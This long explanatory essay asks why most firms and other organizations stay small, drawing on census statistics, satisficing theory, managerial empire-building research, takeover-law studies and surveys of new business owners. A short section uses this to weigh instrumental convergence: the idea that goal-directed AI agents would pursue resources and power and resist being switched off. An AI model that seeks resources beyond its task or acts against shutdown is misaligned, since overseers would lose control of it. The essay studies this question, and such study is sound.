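# Why some goal-directed organizations choose not to expand, and what that implies for AI

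## What it means for an organization to stay small by choice

Most firms, charities, universities and religious orders could do more for their goals with more staff, money or customers. A charity that doubles its budget, for example, can usually help more people. Yet most organizations stay small for as long as they exist. Economists disagree about why. Some think the people in charge don't want to grow, while others think growth is harder than it looks from outside. Both groups have to explain how small organizations survive alongside rivals that expand. The same disagreement bears on whether an AI system with a goal would keep gathering resources or would at some point have enough.

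### How small most organizations are

The best statistics cover firms. *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) used US Census data on the roughly 6 million American firms that had paid employees in 2007. About 90 percent of them had fewer than 20 employees. Together, these small firms employed about 20 percent of private-sector workers and took in about 15 percent of sales.

The number of firms has barely changed since. In 2022, the latest year with a full Census breakdown, 5.72 million firms had 1 to 19 employees, according to the *2025 Small Business Profile* (2025) from the US Small Business Administration's research office, the Office of Advocacy. These firms made up 89.4 percent of all employers. Only 21,041 firms had 500 or more employees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026). Another 29.8 million businesses had no employees,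 nearly twice as many as in 1997, and the Census Bureau (2026) counted 30.4 million such businesses for 2023. With these included, about 98 percent of American businesses have fewer than 20 employees.

The typical firm is about as small as it ever was, but small firms now account for less of the economy. The 20 percent employment share for 2007 is a generous rounding, since *Major Industries by NAICs Codes*, a table of private employers for 2006, puts firms with fewer than 20 employees at 18.0 percent of employment. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Size Standards* (2022) gives 15.7 percent for 2019, but it uses a different Census survey, which may explain some of the drop. The rise in large firms' share is easier to trust. Firms with 500 or more employees had 49.8 percent of employment in 2006 and 54.1 percent in 2022. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024) found that the share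 of all business receipts going to firms with fewer than 500 employees fell from 56.8 percent in 1963 to 35.6 percent in 2017.

Many small firms are young, but most are not on their way to becoming large. Roughly half of new American business locations close within five years, and about a quarter last fifteen. Hurst and Pugsley found that most of the survivors do not grow by any significant margin.

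### Three reasons to stop

An organization can stop growing because it has reached its goal, because something blocks further growth, or because it would gain nothing overall by growing further. The third reason is easy to overlook, and it applies even to an organization whose greed has no limit.

Economists call a firm a profit maximizer if its managers make the expected discounted sum of its payouts as large as possible. If the firm pays out π₀ this year, π₁ next year and so on, and r is the yearly discount rate, they maximize the expected value of π₀ + π₁/(1+r) + π₂/(1+r)² + …. No amount of profit is enough for these managers, but the firm's size still has a limit because they hire another worker only if that worker adds more to the sum than he or she costs.

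An outsider can learn little from a business's size, as a made-up case with three plumbing businesses shows. Suppose a business with n plumbers makes a yearly profit of 60n − 5n² thousand dollars. The first term is what the plumbers bring in after wages, at $60,000 each. The second is the cost of scheduling, checking and quarrelling, which rises faster than the number of plumbers. Profit peaks at $180,000, with six plumbers.

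One owner of a plumbing firm regards $130,000 a year as plenty and stops at three plumbers, who yield $135,000, because two would yield only $100,000. A second owner wants six plumbers but can borrow only enough for three vans. A third works in a poorer town, where each plumber brings in $30,000 rather than $60,000, and profit peaks at $45,000 with three plumbers. The three firms look identical in the census, and their differences show only when circumstances change.

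| Owner | Plumbers now | After an offer of cheap credit | After each plumber brings in $20,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content with $130,000 | 3 | 3 | 3, or even 2 |
| Cannot borrow | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Maximizes profit in a poor town | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Cheap credit picks out the owner whom the bank was holding back. It does nothing to distinguish the contented owner from the maximizer in the poor town, because neither has any use for the money. To tell those two apart one has to make growth more profitable and then watch. The maximizer hires. The contented owner does not, and could now reach $130,000 with two plumbers. (This assumes that the owner's idea of "plenty" stays put, and people who get richer often revise it.)

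The contented owner shows restraint by choice, because growth is feasible and would be profitable, but the owner does not want it. The blocked firm and the firm for which growth would be unprofitable show restraint by constraint. An owner who turns down profit because a bigger firm would take up their weekends is still restrained by choice.

That last owner's ambition may still be unbounded. Ambition is bounded here if some finite size or level of resources would fully satisfy the goal. Someone who trades profit for free time may want ever more of both and have to choose between them. If a manager did all the work and never needed watching, the owner would no longer face that choice and might happily expand. An organization with bounded ambition can also be large. A campaign to eradicate a disease has a goal it can finish, but it may need many thousands of staff to do so.

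The contented plumber is also a satisficer. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s to mean searching until an option is good enough, instead of looking for the best one. The threshold for good enough is called the aspiration level, which is $130,000 in this case. Satisficing is a way of deciding, whereas bounded ambition is a feature of the goal, and one can occur without the other. For example, a person with a finite goal might never stop taking steps to make sure of reaching it.

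The reasons are rarely as easy to separate in real data as they are in the table. Hurst and Pugsley found that 40 narrow industries, out of 294, contain about two-thirds of all American firms with fewer than 20 employees. These are trades such as plumbing, law, dentistry, car repair and restaurants, which mostly sell a standard service to local customers. In the skilled crafts, firms of that size employ 48 percent of all workers, far above the average for the economy. This concentration could arise because large firms have no advantage in such work, so growth would not pay, or because people who want a small business of their own choose trades where they can have one.

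### What an organization can limit

An organization that limits itself may limit only its operations (staff, output and markets), only its reserves (capital kept as insurance against losses), or only its rate of growth, which is separate from its final size. The word "small" does not distinguish between these cases.

A hospital's trustees might want to keep forty beds open and never add another. Their goal for operations is bounded. But a fire, a lawsuit or a bad decade could close the hospital, and savings make that less likely without ever ruling it out. Because each further million adds a little more safety, trustees who cared only about keeping the forty beds open could go on saving indefinitely while the building stayed the same size. Whether they should stop depends on what else they value and what they would have to give up for a little more safety.

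A limit on an organization's growth rate does not limit its eventual size. A firm that holds itself to 5 percent a year doubles in about fourteen years and is about 130 times its original size after a century. Its owners may be patient and have no final size in mind.

Most of these statistics use headcount, which measures only an organization's operations, and measures them imperfectly. The Congressional Research Service describes a 1956 congressional hearing at which Jules Abels, an economic adviser to the Small Business Administration, defended classifying manufacturers by number of employees. Abels argued that a factory with 400 workers makes about twice as much as one with 200, unless automation has given one of them a great advantage. He thought the measure was useless in the distributive trades, since one person might sell as much as a hundred. Headcount is even less informative for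 an organization in which software does much of the work. Such an organization could grow enormously in output and wealth and still be counted among the smallest in the census.

### Why the record matters for AI

The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A company loosely fits this description too. It can own property, outlast its founders and pursue an aim that few of its employees share. Organizations are the most familiar goal-directed agents other than individual humans, so they are the obvious place to look for precedents.

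The worry about AI agents rests largely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, above all survival and resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a convergent instrumental goal as one whose attainment would make the agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". An agent that wants to cure malaria and one that wants to make paperclips both do better with more money and computers, and both fail if someone switches them off. So one could predict something about an agent's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goal. Philosophers dispute how far this goes, and Tarsney sees some truth in the thesis but doubts how much it can predict.

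Both sides of the dispute over whether AI systems will seek power use organizations as evidence. Those who expect power-seeking can point to companies and empires that kept acquiring more long after they had everything their founders needed, while sceptics can point to the millions of firms that pursue their goals for years without trying to take over anything.

An organization's size alone is not evidence for or against instrumental convergence. The plumber who cannot get a loan is not a counterexample, since that owner would take the resources if a bank offered them. Neither is the maximizer in the poor town, because the usefulness of resources doesn't imply that an agent should buy them at a loss. Only restraint by choice counts against the idea that goal-directed agents expand by default, and the census doesn't measure how common that is. A giant company might have grown because its market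 was large, without any further desire for power.

People run organizations, and people get tired, dislike managing strangers and retire. If that is why so many firms stop growing, even clear cases of firms choosing to stay small may be weak evidence about how an organization run by AI agents would behave.

Competition gives a reason to expect expansion that, unlike the instrumental argument, does not depend on what an agent wants. In what economists call market selection, competition, bankruptcy and the allocation of capital determine which organizations survive and grow. The contented plumber gives up $45,000 a year. A rival who ran the same business with six plumbers could use that money to advertise, cut prices or offer to buy the contented plumber's firm. If that happens often enough, expanding firms will come to dominate the trade even if most people who open a plumbing business would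 rather stay small.

### Three explanations and where they divide

Economists have three main explanations for the size at which organizations settle. The first is that hired managers gain pay and standing from running something bigger, so they expand the organization unless owners, lenders or competitors hold them back. On this view, small firms are largely those whose owners still run them. The second is that many owners are content to stay small, which Hurst and Pugsley support with survey data on people who were just starting a business. The third is that owners would like to grow, but one manager can direct only so much activity before quality falls (economists call this the span of control), and delegating decisions to other managers is risky when the owner cannot trust or check them.

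These views can all be true of different firms, but they lead to different predictions about the same firm. A small business that gets better management or cheaper capital should grow if internal limits were holding it back, but stay the same size if its owner was content. If managers are the ones who want growth, a firm should grow faster after a salaried manager replaces its owner. Economists have tested the first kind of change in field experiments, and there are many historical cases of the second.

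Competition matters for all three, and it threatens the contented owners most. If market selection removes firms that pass up profit, most of the small firms that have lasted must be small for some reason other than their owners' contentment. If selection is slow, or removes only firms that fail to cover their costs, an organization can decide it has enough and stay small for generations.

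## The view that managers push for growth

In most large companies, the people who decide whether to expand own very little of the company. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a representative sample of large American public firms in which 90 percent of chief executives held less than 5 percent of the shares. If an expansion loses money, the shareholders bear nearly all of the loss, and the chief executive still has a bigger company to run. Around 1960, several economists concluded from this that large firms expand by default, past the size that best serves their owners, until somebody stops them.

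### Sales, growth and staff as goals

William Baumol gave the simplest version of this view in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959). He proposed that executives try to maximize sales revenue, as long as profit stays high enough to satisfy shareholders.

Suppose a firm that makes q units a year takes in 100q − q² thousand dollars (it has to cut its price to sell more) and spends 20q + 600. Its profit is 80q − q² − 600, which peaks at 1,000 when it makes 40 units. If the shareholders will accept a profit of 975, the manager can raise output to 45 units, which increases revenue from 2,400 to 2,475. A 46th unit would reduce profit to 964, so the manager stops at 45.

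The owners have lost 2.5 percent of their profit and the firm is 12.5 percent bigger. The loss is small compared with the growth because profit curves are flat near the top. In this example the loss is (q − 40)², so the first unit beyond 40 costs the owners only 1, while the fifth costs them 9. Owners who tolerate slightly lower profit therefore allow a lot of expansion. But revenue peaks at 50 units, so a manager who wants still more sales has to find another product or market.

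Baumol's manager satisfices on profit but maximizes sales. The contented plumber also accepts less profit than the business could make, but takes the difference as free time, while this manager spends it on expansion. So an organization that is satisfied with some level of profit may still expand, depending on what the people in charge pursue instead of more profit.

As with the plumbers, we can distinguish the types by how they respond to a change in circumstances. Suppose the government charges the firm a flat yearly fee of 16. A profit maximizer keeps making 40 units, because no other output would earn more. The sales maximizer has to cut output to 43 to get profit back to 975.

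Robin Marris, in *The Economic Theory of Managerial Capitalism* (1964), replaced size with the rate of growth, and the shareholders' patience with the threat of takeover. Take a firm that earns a yearly profit of p on each dollar of capital. To grow at a rate g it must put g back into the business, which leaves p − g for the shareholders. That payment grows at the rate g as well, so if investors discount the future at 10 percent a year, each dollar of the firm's capital is worth

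v = (p − g)/(0.10 − g).

Faster growth also lowers p. New products need expensive marketing, and managers can train and absorb new colleagues only so fast, a limit that the economist Edith Penrose had described a few years earlier. Suppose that p = 0.14 − 15g².

| Growth per year | Profit per $100 of capital | Paid to shareholders | Market value per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $14.00 | $14.00 | 1.40 |
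| 1.5% | $13.66 | $12.16 | 1.43 |
| 3% | $12.65 | $9.65 | 1.38 |
| 5% | $10.25 | $5.25 | 1.05 |
| 6% | $8.60 | $2.60 | 0.65 |

Shareholders would choose growth of about 1.5 percent, where the market value of each dollar of capital peaks. Marris's managers want to grow as fast as they can without losing their jobs. If the share price is low, an outsider may buy the company, dismiss them and run it for profit. Takeovers are expensive and uncertain, so the price has to fall considerably before anyone tries. If the managers are safe as long as each dollar of capital is valued at $1.05 or more, they can grow at 5 percent. After thirty years their firm will be more than four times its original size, compared with about one and a half times at the shareholders' rate. Each dollar of capital will be worth about 27 percent less than at that rate.

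These managers have no final size in mind. The theory also predicts that firms will grow faster when takeovers become harder, and economists can test this. If a new law let the value fall to 0.90 before a raider appeared, growth in this example would rise to nearly 5.5 percent.

Oliver Williamson's *The Economics of Discretionary Behavior*, also from 1964, took a broader view of what managers like. In his model, they value having more subordinates, perquisites such as offices and expense accounts, and money they can invest as they please. They spend more on all of these than would maximize profit, as long as reported profit stays acceptable. Williamson therefore expected head offices to grow in good years and to shrink sharply in bad ones without much harm to output. In *Corporate Governance over the Business Cycle*, Philippon (2003) built a model on a similar idea, in which managers tend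 to over-invest and shareholders tolerate it more in good times. He found that badly governed firms fluctuate more with the economy than well-governed ones.

### Money with nowhere good to go

By the 1980s the argument had moved from everyday output decisions to spare cash. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) defined free cash flow as the money left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. A firm run for its shareholders would return this money to them, but Jensen thought managers had several reasons to keep it. Growth puts more resources under their control, their pay tends to rise with sales, and firms that reward middle managers with promotions need a steady supply of new posts. A manager who pays out the cash also has to ask investors for money the next time the firm needs it, which invites their scrutiny.

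Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, and so did expectations of further price rises, which left the companies rich in an industry that needed to shrink. The ten largest had total cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. They kept exploring heavily, although by one set of estimates the oil they found was worth at most 90 cents for each dollar spent, and possibly less than 60. They also bought businesses they knew little about, such as the retailer Marcor, which Mobil acquired, and a maker of office equipment, which Exxon bought. When an oil company announced that it would explore more, its share price tended to fall.

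Jensen's remedy was debt. A manager can cut a dividend, but one who misses an interest payment may end up in bankruptcy court. A firm that borrows heavily and gives the proceeds to its shareholders has therefore committed its future cash. Takeovers worked in a similar way. Jensen put shareholders' gains from three oil mergers alone at over $17 billion, and attributed those gains largely to cuts in exploration and surplus capacity.

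The oil case is imperfect evidence about what managers want. Executives who had just watched the price of oil rise tenfold may have sincerely believed that it would rise again. Investors disagreed, but a bad forecast doesn't show that the executives wanted growth for its own sake. A cleaner test would give firms a large sum of money without changing their prospects.

### What eleven firms did with a windfall

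Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, found such a test in lawsuits. They began with 110 companies that had won or lost awards between 1980 and 1986. They excluded every case in which the award might have affected the firm's current opportunities, for instance because it restrained an active competitor or concerned a product still in production. They also required the award to be large relative to the firm's income, which left eleven winners. Most of these had won damages over old contracts or discontinued products, and four had beaten AT&T in antitrust suits. The median award was $8.9 million after taxes and legal fees, or 22 percent of the firm's assets. The largest by far was the $2.3 billion that Pennzoil got from Texaco.

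These firms had poor prospects. The stock market valued the median firm at 52 cents for each dollar of assets on its books, so another dollar invested in the business would probably be worth much less than a dollar. If managers served their shareholders, they should have returned most of the money to investors.

Very little of it did. The median firm did not raise its dividend. It sensibly spent only 6 percent of the award on extra investment in its existing operations, but over the following years it bought other businesses for about as much as the whole award. DASA, a former maker of telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business. The median firm's long-term debt rose 46 percent, though one might expect a firm with new money and few investment ideas to pay off some debt. The top three executives typically received extra cash worth 16 percent of the award.

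The median firm did spend 29 percent of its award on buying back shares, but most of that money went to large outside shareholders, who were best placed to challenge the managers. Berkey Photo, for example, paid above the market price to buy out an investor who held 16 percent of its shares and had planned to raise that stake to 45 percent.

Blanchard and colleagues also considered a more favorable explanation, that these firms may have had good projects but could not convince investors of it until the windfall let them go ahead. Only one of the eleven firms, Jamesbury, seems to fit. It started building a plant for new products, and its market value rose by more than the award. By the simplest of three measures, the median firm was worth $31 million less after three years than if it had put its research, investment and acquisition money into a safe asset earning 10 percent. The other two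 measures showed losses of $20 million and almost zero, so it is less certain that the firms wasted the money than that they spent it.

Eleven firms, many of them in trouble, are not enough to show what managers in general want, but their behavior suggests that size may not have been the goal. The managers were willing to shrink their old businesses, and used the awards to pay for closures and layoffs that they could not have afforded before. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that the managers wanted the firm to survive and stay independent, with themselves in charge. New subsidiaries helped keep the firm independent, because a raider can use cash immediately but has to manage or sell an oil well.

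The fear was reasonable, since three of the eleven firms made no significant acquisitions after their awards, and all three had merged into other companies within about three years. The firms that held on to their money disappeared, whereas in models of firm survival, competition usually punishes waste. If other managers are spending freely on acquisitions, even a manager with no wish to expand may have to spend the firm's cash before another company buys the firm and spends it.

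### The quiet life

Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed business combination laws. These required anyone who bought a large block of a company's shares without the board's prior consent to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Raiders in the 1980s often financed their bids by selling parts of the target, so a long delay could make a takeover unaffordable, and in Marris's terms this lowered the danger point.

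Bertrand and Mullainathan used these laws to study how managers behave when they are better protected from takeovers. Each law covered the firms registered in that state, wherever their factories were. This made it possible to compare, for example, two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware corporation and the other by a Californian one, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. A slump in New York would affect both factories, but Delaware's law protected only the Delaware firm's managers. The study made such comparisons using about 224,000 yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

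Protected firms did not measurably change in total size, though they should have expanded if managers want growth. In a normal year, about 6.5 percent of plants were new to their firm, either built or bought. After a law passed, that rate fell by about two percentage points. The rate of plant closures and sales, normally 9 percent, fell by about as much, so the two changes roughly cancelled out. Blue-collar wages rose by about 1 percent and white-collar wages by about 4 percent, while productivity and the return on capital slipped.

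The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life, and Bertrand and Mullainathan borrowed the phrase. Closing an old plant means a fight with the union, and opening a new one means months of difficult decisions and perhaps quarrels with colleagues over who will run it. Managers who no longer feared for their jobs seem to have avoided both. To the extent that the plants they didn't build would have been profitable, the managers chose restraint at the owners' expense.

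One result does fit the older theories. Williamson said managers would use their freedom to add head-office staff, and employment in the protected firms' administrative offices rose by roughly a tenth, although the estimate is imprecise.

The windfall study and the quiet life study partly contradict each other, but both could be right if managers mainly want security. Managers who had cash and feared a raider bought companies to make their own harder to take over. Without that threat, they had much less reason to buy. On that reading, managers pursue growth when they are threatened, which is nearly the reverse of what Marris predicted.

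### Whether the laws protected anyone

All of this assumes that the laws made managers safer, which takeover lawyers doubt. The legal scholar Marcel Kahan remarked in NYU Law's *Adverse Reaction* that "from the perspective of a corporate M&A lawyer," the statutes "matter very, very little, if at all." Companies already had a stronger defence, the poison pill. A board that adopts one can give every shareholder except the raider the right to new shares, which dilutes the raider's stake and makes the takeover ruinously expensive. Delaware's highest court approved the device in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law. A board can usually adopt a pill within a day, so even a company without one is protected if a raider appears.

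Catan and Kahan developed the objection in *The Law and Finance of Antitakeover Statutes* (2016). They argued that the effect of a takeover law cannot be judged without considering the other defences a firm already had, and that the finance studies had not considered them. They also re-ran three influential studies and traced each result to mistakes in data or design.

One of their complaints was that researchers used a database that lists only a company's latest state of registration and applies it to all earlier years. Bertrand and Mullainathan had used registrations from 1995, but they checked 200 of their firms by hand and found that only three had moved, all to Delaware several years before it passed its law. Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, later corrected the registrations in a similar dataset and found that the estimates hardly changed. So this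 mistake probably did not produce the results.

Finance scholars partly conceded the point. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, counted 81 papers that had used such antitakeover laws to identify effects on firms. When they accounted for other statutes, court rulings and the firms that had lobbied for the laws, many of the effects faded, but a few remained. Firms covered by a business combination law still had higher overheads, and their assets grew about four percentage points a year more slowly than other firms'. The slower growth again fits the idea that managers prefer a quiet life, and it goes against Marris's view that they push for growth.

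But Baker's own tests cast doubt on even these results. Because states passed their laws in different years, the usual method sometimes compares newly covered firms with firms that a law already covered, which can give a wrong answer if a law's effects build up gradually. Baker used methods that avoid this comparison, and also checked year by year whether the gap between covered and uncovered firms opened when the law took effect. Often it did not, and little consistent effect was left. Baker also cites *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2023), which warns that when many researchers test many outcomes on the same event, some will find effects by chance. Researchers still use the laws, however. *Poison Pills in the Shadow of the Law* (Cremers, Sepe and colleagues, 2026) studies the statutes that strengthened a company's right to adopt a pill, which is at least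 the defence that lawyers take seriously.

If the critics are right, the quiet life study is much weaker evidence about managers than it seemed. A law that protected nobody would not change the size of firms, whether their managers wanted growth or an easy life. Losing the best-known evidence against empire building would not show that Baumol and Marris were right, because the main evidence for it would still come from a declining oil industry and eleven lawsuits.

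### Managers differ, and so do their restraints

Work that doesn't depend on these laws suggests that managers may not share a single preference about growth. Bertrand and Schoar (2001), in *Managing with Style*, followed top executives as they moved between companies and found that much of the variation in how firms invest, borrow and organize themselves was associated with the individual manager. Only some executives are empire builders. This may also explain why studies of acquisitions tend to find empire building while studies of all firms tend not to, since a sample of acquisitions over-represents the managers who like making them.

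Competition matters as well. Giroud and Mueller, in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that firms' performance fell after business combination laws only in industries with weak competition. Wages, input costs and overheads all rose in those industries, which they also interpreted as managers enjoying a quiet life. Their study relies on the same disputed laws, so the doubts about those laws apply here too. But if the laws had changed nothing, it is not obvious why effects would appear just where managers had the most slack, although chance and flawed comparisons can also produce patterns.

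Owners have also had forty years to respond to Jensen. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits him with helping to make American corporate governance more efficient. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, a review of research on payouts, reports that mature companies at the stage of returning cash to investors now make up most of the stock market's value. This counts against the view that big companies always keep their money and grow, but less against Jensen, who never claimed that managers would hoard cash whatever the owners did. Large payouts could mean that managers have lost interest in expansion, or that shareholders have become better at taking the money from them.

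That ambiguity arises because the theory attributes restraint to pressures from outside management. Shareholders demand a minimum profit, lenders demand interest, raiders watch the share price, and competition leaves less profit to waste. If these pressures are what keep a firm at a moderate size, it should start growing when they ease. The least restrained organizations should then be those whose surplus belongs to nobody, such as universities and charities. They have no shareholders to claim their savings, and no raider can buy them. Only trustees, donors and lenders can keep their managers from expanding the budget.

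Managers who own a large share of the firm should be less inclined to expand too far, since they would lose their own money. The windfall cases only partly support this. Howell and Jamesbury, where managers and their families owned large stakes, paid out 43 and 56 percent of their awards in extra dividends. Yet Bio-Rad, whose managers held more than half of its full-voting shares, paid no extra dividend and spent more than its award on acquisitions.

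When one person owns and runs the whole business, as in many of the small firms in the census, there is no conflict between owner and manager. The theory explains why such an owner would not expand beyond the most profitable size, but not why the owner would stop growing before reaching it.

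## The view that many owners are content to stay small

An owner who keeps a business below its most profitable size may not want a bigger one. The obvious way to find out is to ask, preferably early, because someone whose business has been stuck at three employees for ten years has good reason to say that was always the plan, even if it wasn't.

### What new owners want

The Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics began questioning people before their businesses were properly running. In the autumn of 2005 it screened 31,845 Americans and found 1,214 who were at this stage of setting up a business. It interviewed them in 2006 and then once a year for four years. Hurst and Pugsley later analysed the answers.

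The interviewers asked people to choose between two statements, "I want this new business to be as large as possible" and "I want a size I can manage myself or with a few key employees". Only 24 percent wanted the largest possible business. The median person expected to have four employees after five years, and only about one in ten expected 29 or more. Among those already taking in some revenue, the median expectation was three.

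By 2010 only 162 of the group had revenue from the business they had described in 2006, and even among these, just 28 percent had originally wanted it to be as large as possible.

The interviewers also asked why people wanted to start a business, and recorded up to two reasons in each person's own words. About half gave at least one reason that had nothing to do with money, such as being their own boss, setting their own hours or enjoying the work. Forty-one percent mentioned a good business idea or a new product, and 34 percent mentioned income. Only 4 percent were starting a business because they lacked a job.

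People with a new idea or product were 8 percentage points more likely to want the largest possible business than people with non-financial motives. The difference in expected size was greatest among the most ambitious. The top tenth of those with ideas expected at least 40 employees after five years, compared with about 15 for the top tenth of those who wanted independence or enjoyable work.

So most of these people planned to stay small before experience could have disappointed them. This is the best direct evidence that owners often stay small by preference, but it is weaker than it looks.

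The question's wording is one problem, because someone who would love to run a large company but doubts they could manage one would probably choose "a size I can manage". Someone who wants fifty employees has no good answer. The question also concerns the size of operations, and nobody asked respondents how much profit would be enough. When economists discussed the paper at the Brookings Institution in 2011, Robert Gordon cited a newspaper report that start-ups were opening with about a third fewer employees than in the 1990s, and suggested that information technology was the reason. If so, a preference for few staff is becoming a weaker sign of how large a business someone wants.

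The stated motives are also hard to take at face value. Edward Lazear said at the same meeting that he routinely asked his MBA students whether they were studying for the money, and that only a handful ever said yes. He thought it would be better to ask people how much income they would give up to be their own boss.

The biggest gap is that nobody has shown these motives affected growth. In their introduction, Hurst and Pugsley write that owners without innovative motives were less likely to grow their businesses in the following years. But when they compared the sizes of the businesses in 2010, they found no statistical difference between the groups, because nearly all the surviving businesses had one employee or none. With so little growth to compare, we can't tell from the survey whether owners' wishes or something else kept these businesses small.

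### The price of independence

If people value running a small business, they should be willing to earn less to do it, and there is some evidence that they are. Barton Hamilton found in 2000 that the median small business owner earned less over time than he or she would have earned as an employee. Self-employed people leave out about a quarter of their income in household surveys, which explains part of this gap, but Hurst and Pugsley think some of it remains after correcting for this. But when Lazear controlled for differences between individuals in his own data, the self-employed earned more.

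Hurst and Pugsley (2015), in *Wealth, Tastes, and Entrepreneurial Choice*, model an economy in which people open businesses only because they like having one of their own. The people in the model are equally able and equally lucky, and they need no capital. They differ only in their wealth and in how much they like owning a business. Small businesses miss out on the savings that come with scale, so people who want independence choose trades where those savings are small, like plumbing, and avoid ones where they are large, like car manufacturing. As in the American economy, small firms in the model cluster in a few trades, and their owners earn less than employees do.

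The model also explains why business owners tend to be rich. Suppose a plumber can earn $80,000 a year as an employee or $65,000 working alone. Suppose also that satisfaction from money is the natural logarithm of savings plus income, in thousands of dollars, and that independence adds 0.05 to it. For a plumber with $20,000 in savings, the lower income reduces satisfaction by ln(100/85), or 0.16, which is more than independence adds, so the plumber stays an employee. For one with $500,000, it reduces satisfaction by only ln(580/565), or 0.03, so the richer plumber opens a business. An economist who saw only that richer people were more likely to own businesses might conclude that the poorer plumber couldn't get a loan.

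Lower earnings among owners would show only that people will accept less money to own a business, not that they want to keep it small. A love of independence would stop a firm from growing only if the benefits of independence shrank as the firm grew. That is plausible for flexible hours, but less so for not having to take orders, since an owner with fifty employees is still their own boss.

At the Brookings meeting, Susan Woodward raised another difficulty, which was that self-employment had fallen 13 percent from its 2007 peak while payroll employment had fallen 5 percent. If owners were mainly in business for reasons other than money, one might expect them to carry on through a recession. I don't think this counts for much, since an owner who loves the work still has to pay the rent, but it suggests that an owner's contentment gives a business limited protection when money runs short.

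### Large firms in small trades

A dentist might also plan to have four employees because growth would not be profitable in a trade that depends on one person's skill. Someone who knows this may reasonably expect to stay small, and may then describe that expectation as what they wanted. Hurst and Pugsley accept that this could explain part of their results.

The economist John Haltiwanger, in a comment published with Hurst and Pugsley's paper, doubted that these trades were naturally small. He examined twenty trades with large numbers of small businesses and found that in more than half of them, the average worker's firm had over 1,000 people. The average accountant worked in a firm with more than 15,000. Differences between narrowly defined industries explained only 12 percent of the variation in whether a firm had fewer than 20 employees, and 6 percent of the variation in firm growth.

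Haltiwanger also found that these trades created jobs faster than the average industry. More than 80 percent of their new jobs came from start-ups and from firms growing by over 20 percent a year. The typical young firm barely grows, but a few grow so fast that the average is high.

This evidence is weaker for some trades than others. The average worker in dentistry was in a firm of only 53 people, and in several of the building trades the figure was about 100. Businesses in the same industry may also do different work. Hurst and Pugsley point to research showing that large manufacturing plants made standard goods while small ones made custom goods. Similarly, an accountant who does tax returns for local shops does different work from a firm that audits multinationals.

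To the extent that Haltiwanger is right, though, his point also supports the view that many owners are content to stay small. If a trade does not force firms to stay small, then more of its small firms could have grown, and some of their owners may have chosen not to. Haltiwanger himself prefers the explanation in standard economic models, where firms differ in how productive they are and how much demand they face, and a few do extremely well. These models produce many small firms and a few very large ones without assuming that any owner is content to stay small. Hurst and Pugsley's model produces many of the same facts while assuming that everyone is equally productive, so the sizes of firms can't show which explanation is right.

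Regulation could also discourage growth, since many American rules apply only above a certain size. For example, firms with fewer than 15 employees are exempt from the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act, and some age discrimination rules apply only to firms with 20 or more. But most new owners expected to have about four employees, so they would have stopped well before these thresholds.

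### Differences that exist from the start

If owners' plans matter, firms should differ in their prospects from the day they open. Using Census records, Sterk, Sedláček and Pugsley (2021) estimated in *The Nature of Firm Growth* that most of the differences in how fast start-ups grow come from factors settled before opening, rather than from lasting good or bad luck afterwards.

*The Nature of Firm Growth* examines how well a firm's early size predicts its later size. If all firms were drifting towards the same size and only luck kept them apart, early differences would keep fading. The 2019 working paper version, by Pugsley, Sedláček and Sterk, reports a correlation of 0.55 between size at opening and size ten years later. If that correlation faded at a constant rate, it would be about 0.32 after nineteen years. It was actually 0.44, which suggests that firms are heading for different sizes.

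In a simplified version of their model, a firm's size follows the rule

uₜ = ρuₜ₋₁ + θ,

where u is the logarithm of the number of employees, ρ is a number below 1 that says how slowly the firm adjusts, and θ is set before it opens. Whatever size it begins at, the firm ends up where u = θ/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.8, a firm with θ = 0.28 settles at about four employees, and one with θ = 0.78 at about fifty. The full model adds luck to this, along with differences in where firms start.

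Pugsley and colleagues estimate that factors fixed before a firm opens account for over 90 percent of the differences in firm size in the first year and about 40 percent after twenty years. The later share is still large, but it implies that most of the differences between twenty-year-old firms come from what happened after they opened.

θ is a number fitted to the data, and it doesn't show why a firm stays small. It would be 0.28 whether the owner wants only four employees, could never manage more than four, or has an idea that will only ever attract enough customers for four. The researchers removed average differences between detailed industries before making their estimates, so the result doesn't merely reflect the gap between plumbing and car-making. But technology and demand also vary within an industry. One plumber may plan to mend taps and another to fit the pipes in hospitals. Pugsley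 and colleagues mention scalable technology and business ideas as possible causes, and say that finding the real ones would require data on owners' skills, plans and finances.

They also found that start-ups that grow very fast have become rarer since the mid-1980s, which is ambiguous in the same way. Perhaps fewer ambitious people are starting businesses, but it could equally be that ambitious people now have fewer good opportunities.

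### When good enough stops being enough

An owner who is content today may want more next year, depending on how their aspiration level changes. The theory of satisficing is therefore relevant.

Simon's own example, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), was a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers come one at a time, and the seller takes the first that is high enough. Simon expected readers to object that anyone would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. He replied that the seller may never have both offers at once, and that working out the best price to hold out for would require nearly complete information about future offers.

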